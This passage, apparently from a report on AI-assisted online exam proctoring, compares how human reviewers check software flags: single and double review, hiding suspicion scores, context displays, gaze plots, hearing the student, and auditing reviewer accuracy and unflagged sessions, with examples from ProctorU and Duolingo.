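Flags are less likely to go unopened when trained staff review them first, as the gap between Iowa's instructors and its central department suggests. This approach also takes time and money. According to its technical manual, Duolingo (2025) uses trained proctors with expertise in language teaching or applied linguistics, quizzes them weekly on changes to the process and has experienced proctors shadow newer ones. The company's standards, described in *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024), also require proctors to understand how their AI tools work.

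ProctorU adopted this approach in 2021, when it replaced its AI-only service with one in which two people check a flag before the instructor gets a report. Its parent company, Meazure Learning, now sells three services under the ProctorU name, including Live+, in which a proctor watches the exam as it happens. Meazure Learning said in August 2026 that with another of the services, Review+, the institution receives an incident report only if a certified proctor confirms that the activity breaks the exam rules.

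Descriptions of Record+, the third service, conflict. In May 2025, Meazure Learning said that proctors watch every minute of every recorded session. Its page *Convenient and Flexible Online Test Proctoring*, online in March 2026, also says that a certified proctor reviews each session. But *ProctorU Service Line Comparison*, a customer's help page updated that month, calls Record+ "Fully Automated with AI". MSU Denver's *ProctorU Review+* describes Review+ as Record+ plus a review by a ProctorU employee, which implies that Record+ alone doesn't include one. These pages may describe different contracts or older versions of the service. Before buying Record+, a university should ask who watches the recordings and whether a second person still checks each report.

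MSU Denver pays $12 per exam for Review+. Oklahoma State University's *Meazure/ProctorU* lists a Live+ fee of $28.66 for an exam of two to three hours, which the student pays. At those prices, a two-and-a-half-hour calculus exam with 200 students would cost $2,400 with Review+ and $5,732 with Live+.

Instructors still need to check flags themselves after paying for human reviewers. Tufts University's *For Instructors* says that most actions flagged in ProctorU are false positives, even though both the AI and a human proctor contribute to the reports. For example, closing ProctorU before logging out of the course website can trigger a low-priority report. Tufts therefore tells instructors to check the video as well as the report.

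### Two independent reviewers

A second reviewer can stop a student's outcome from depending on one unusually strict person. Suppose each reviewer at the invented university clears 90 per cent of false flags and recognises 90 per cent of the cheating they see, and that reviewers make mistakes independently. The table shows what happens to the 98 false flags and the 12 flagged sessions with cheating.

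| Arrangement | False flags upheld | Cheating sessions recognised | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| Two reviewers, who must both uphold the flag | 1 | 10 | 220 |
| Two reviewers, with a third if they disagree | 3 | 12 | about 240 |

Requiring two people to uphold a flag protects innocent students best, but it misses slightly more cheating. Adding a third reviewer only when the first two disagree protects innocent students better and catches more cheating than a single reviewer does, but it takes more than twice the work.

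Two reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. If both see the word "High" beside the calculus student's name and neither knows that she was allowed paper, they may make the same mistake. At a minimum, the second reviewer should not see the first one's conclusion, and both need the exam rules.

According to Duolingo's manual, at least two proctors independently review every session, and a senior proctor or manager does a third review when necessary. But an undated post on TOEFL Resources, an independent blog, about a question-and-answer session with the company reports that one proctor reviews about 90 per cent of tests and two review about 10 per cent. The company may have changed its process between the two accounts. Either way, Duolingo can spread the cost of its reviewers over a large number of tests, which a single university department cannot do.

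### Watching the clip before seeing the score

Reviewers could watch the clip, write down what the student did and decide whether it broke a rule before seeing the flag's label and suspicion score, so that the software's rating can't influence their first impression. A reviewer who then changes their mind should have to explain why.

Belzak and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think for themselves before they accept an AI's answer. The paper found that this can reduce overreliance on AI, but the support is indirect because the study didn't test people reviewing exam recordings.

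Even without seeing the score, a reviewer who receives a clip knows that the software flagged it. A university could mix in some unflagged clips from the same exam so that receiving a clip no longer implies suspicion, but this would give reviewers more work. Hiding the score also makes it harder for reviewers to decide which sessions to review first, so someone else or the software would have to put them in order.

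### Showing the context around a clip

A short clip can make an ordinary movement look suspicious. Li and colleagues built a display that lets reviewers compare a student's head and mouse movements with their behaviour on other questions and with classmates' behaviour on the same question. In one of their examples, a cluster of abnormal head movements turned out to be a student having a drink.

Sixteen postgraduates, all current or former teaching assistants, tested a simplified version. Each participant judged one set of 20 clips from a mock exam using only the video, and another set using the display. Half the clips in each set showed cheating.

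| | Video alone | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Clips judged correctly | 60.6% | 88.8% |
| Clips without cheating marked as cheating | 31.3% | 1.9% |
| Clips with cheating missed | 50.0% | 21.0% |
| Average time for the set | 464 seconds | 374 seconds |

Unlike the gaze-plot study described below, this one measured accuracy, and the difference is large. Besides adding context, the display revealed when a student had copied and pasted text or left the exam page, which a webcam video may not show. The participants had only 10 minutes for about 15 minutes of video, so they could hardly avoid skipping parts when they had the video alone. The clips without cheating also came from students who had cheated elsewhere in the exam, so the study can't show how often reviewers would wrongly suspect an honest student in a real exam.

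The display requires extra data about students' mouse movements, and one teacher thought it might overwhelm teaching assistants. An instructor can get some of the same benefit without the display by watching the minutes around a flag and checking how a few classmates behaved on the same question. If most of the class looks down during question 4 of the calculus exam, the question probably needs written working.

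### What the gaze plot does

Shih and colleagues designed their tool for Duolingo's proctors, who would otherwise have to watch a whole recording to find every moment when a test-taker looks away. The tool plots each video frame as a point, positioned by the test-taker's estimated gaze direction. When a proctor selects a region of the plot, the video timeline highlights all the frames in which the test-taker was looking in similar directions. A proctor who notices one suspicious glance to the left can jump straight to other glances in that direction.

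When 11 proctors tried the tool on 300 sessions, their decisions had no effect on the test-takers' official results. In the survey, they used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how far they agreed with five statements:

- They felt comfortable using the tool.
- They felt confident that it gave them correct information.
- The instructions made it easy to understand.
- They had no difficulty interpreting its visual elements.
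- It fitted easily into their normal work.

The average ratings were positive, but they measured usability, not whether proctors made better decisions or worked faster. The researchers' planned accuracy test is demanding because proctors with the plot would have to outperform both proctors without it and a simple threshold on the gaze angle.

By July 2025, Duolingo's manual listed a tool that displays gaze direction among its security measures, but the manual's security chapter gives no error rate for it. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, used typing and mouse data to detect copy-typing and groups of people cheating together, so it doesn't show whether the gaze tool improves decisions.

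Making glances easier to find could even make a false accusation more convincing. The student in Fair's investigation often looked up and to her right. A gaze plot would show those glances as a cluster, which a proctor could interpret as a sign of a hidden note or of a habit of looking there to think.

### Hearing the student and recording reasons

Asking the calculus student for an explanation before making a finding gives the reviewer information that the webcam didn't capture, because she knows what she was writing on and may still have the sheet. An instructor could ask what she was doing at a particular time and whether she can show her working. Working that matches her answers supports her explanation, but a missing sheet wouldn't prove that she cheated.

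Talking with a flagged student takes the instructor time and causes the student some worry, so it makes sense to dismiss obvious false flags first. Duolingo hears from test-takers later, after proctors have rejected a test. Test-takers can appeal certain results within 72 hours using a form, and the company replies within four business days. That is quick, but the test-taker has to try to overturn a decision instead of helping the proctor make the right one.

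Recording reasons makes it harder for reviewers to uphold a flag without checking it. A useful record separates what the reviewer saw from what they concluded. A reviewer might write, "Looked down, wrote for a minute, entered an answer. Paper allowed. Dismissed." At two minutes each, writing up the 110 flagged sessions in the invented university would take just under four hours.

A record also helps when the first reviewer is unsure. YouTestMe's *How to Identify Proctored Attempts That Require Additional Review* tells a proctor in that position to note their observations and leave the verdict to someone with more authority. That person would learn very little from the word "suspicious" alone.

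### How an institution can audit its own reviews

An institution should first measure its review rate, counting only recordings that someone watched. It can then calculate the share of each detector's reviewed flags that were dismissed. If reviewers dismiss 95 per cent of look-away flags but 40 per cent of second-face flags, they are probably wasting much more time on look-away flags. However, the dismissal rate alone can't show whether the reviewers were right.

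To measure how often reviewers agree, two people need to review some of the same sessions separately. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two reviewers who each dismissed 90 per cent of flags at random would still agree 82 per cent of the time. An audit should therefore compare the result with the agreement expected by chance, and look closely at the flags that at least one person upheld.

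Duolingo also tracks how often more experienced proctors overturn others' decisions and how long reviews take. Its calibration tool gives proctors the same sessions and shows them the majority's answer. Fake alerts test accuracy better, because the auditors know the correct answer in advance. A university could add fake alerts to finished exams, as long as nobody could later mistake them for real allegations.

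Outcomes by student group can reveal problems that an average hides. In the fake-alert experiment, proctors in the first round rejected 68 per cent of the alerts for Western test-takers, 40 per cent for Indian test-takers and 18 per cent for Chinese test-takers. After the instructions changed, they rejected 87, 58 and 71 per cent. Only the rise for Chinese test-takers was statistically significant. Each group had 15 to 30 people per round, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

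Fauss and Choi (2025), in *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*, propose limiting the false-alarm rate within each group, not just overall. To check this, a university would need to know which flags were false. If it relied on its reviewers' decisions, their bias could hide false alarms, because a group whose false flags they upheld would appear to cheat more.

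### What a sample of unflagged sessions can show

An audit also needs a random sample of unflagged sessions, to look for cheating that the software missed. In the invented university, 8 of the 890 unflagged sessions involve cheating. A random sample of 100 would contain 0.9 of these on average and have about a 62 per cent chance of containing at least one.

The software may have missed some cheating even if the auditors find none. If 25 unflagged sessions involved cheating, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. Finding no cheating in the sample would be strong evidence against a much larger problem, such as 50 missed sessions, provided the auditors could recognise cheating.

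Auditors who found one case would know that the software had missed something, but they would still be very unsure how often it does. Scaling up from that case gives an estimate of about 9 missed sessions, though the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to more than 40.

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every case of cheating in the sample. The chance of finding at least one case falls from 62 to about 57 per cent if they recognise 90 per cent of cases, and to about 14 per cent if they recognise one in six, as in the Twente experiment. Reviewers may also wrongly suspect one of the about 99 honest students in the sample, so a second person should check any suspicion before the university acts on it.

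Combining samples from several exams would give a better estimate. Samples of 100 unflagged sessions from each of ten similar exams would contain about 9 cheating sessions on average. But if each exam lasted an hour, watching the videos at normal speed would take 1,000 hours. A university could reasonably do this over several years for an important exam, but probably not for every weekly quiz.

### Better review or no detector?

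Better review is the right remedy when a recording can show whether a flagged event was cheating. If the software detects a second person, a reviewer can often see whether it was a toddler wandering in or someone giving answers. Removing that detector would lose useful evidence, so it is better to have someone who knows the rules watch the clip.

Removing a detector, or at least giving it no weight, makes more sense when reviewers can't distinguish cheating from permitted behaviour. Suppose reviewers in the invented university recognise only one in six flagged cheating sessions and wrongly uphold one in ten false flags. They would catch 2 cheaters and leave about 10 innocent students under suspicion. Adding reviewers with the same limited view of the desk wouldn't solve this.

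The university should also check how many cheating sessions only the look-away detector flagged, because this matters more than the total number it flagged. If other detectors also flagged 9 of the 12 cheating sessions, reviewers would miss only 3 by removing the look-away detector.

Removing a detector is also the safer choice when the university doesn't have enough trained staff to review the flags but instructors might act on them anyway. If it does have the staff, it can keep a weak detector to choose which recordings to open, without letting the flags count against anyone. Even that is hard to justify for the calculus exam, because a look-away detector would mostly send reviewers to watch students writing on paper they were allowed to use.
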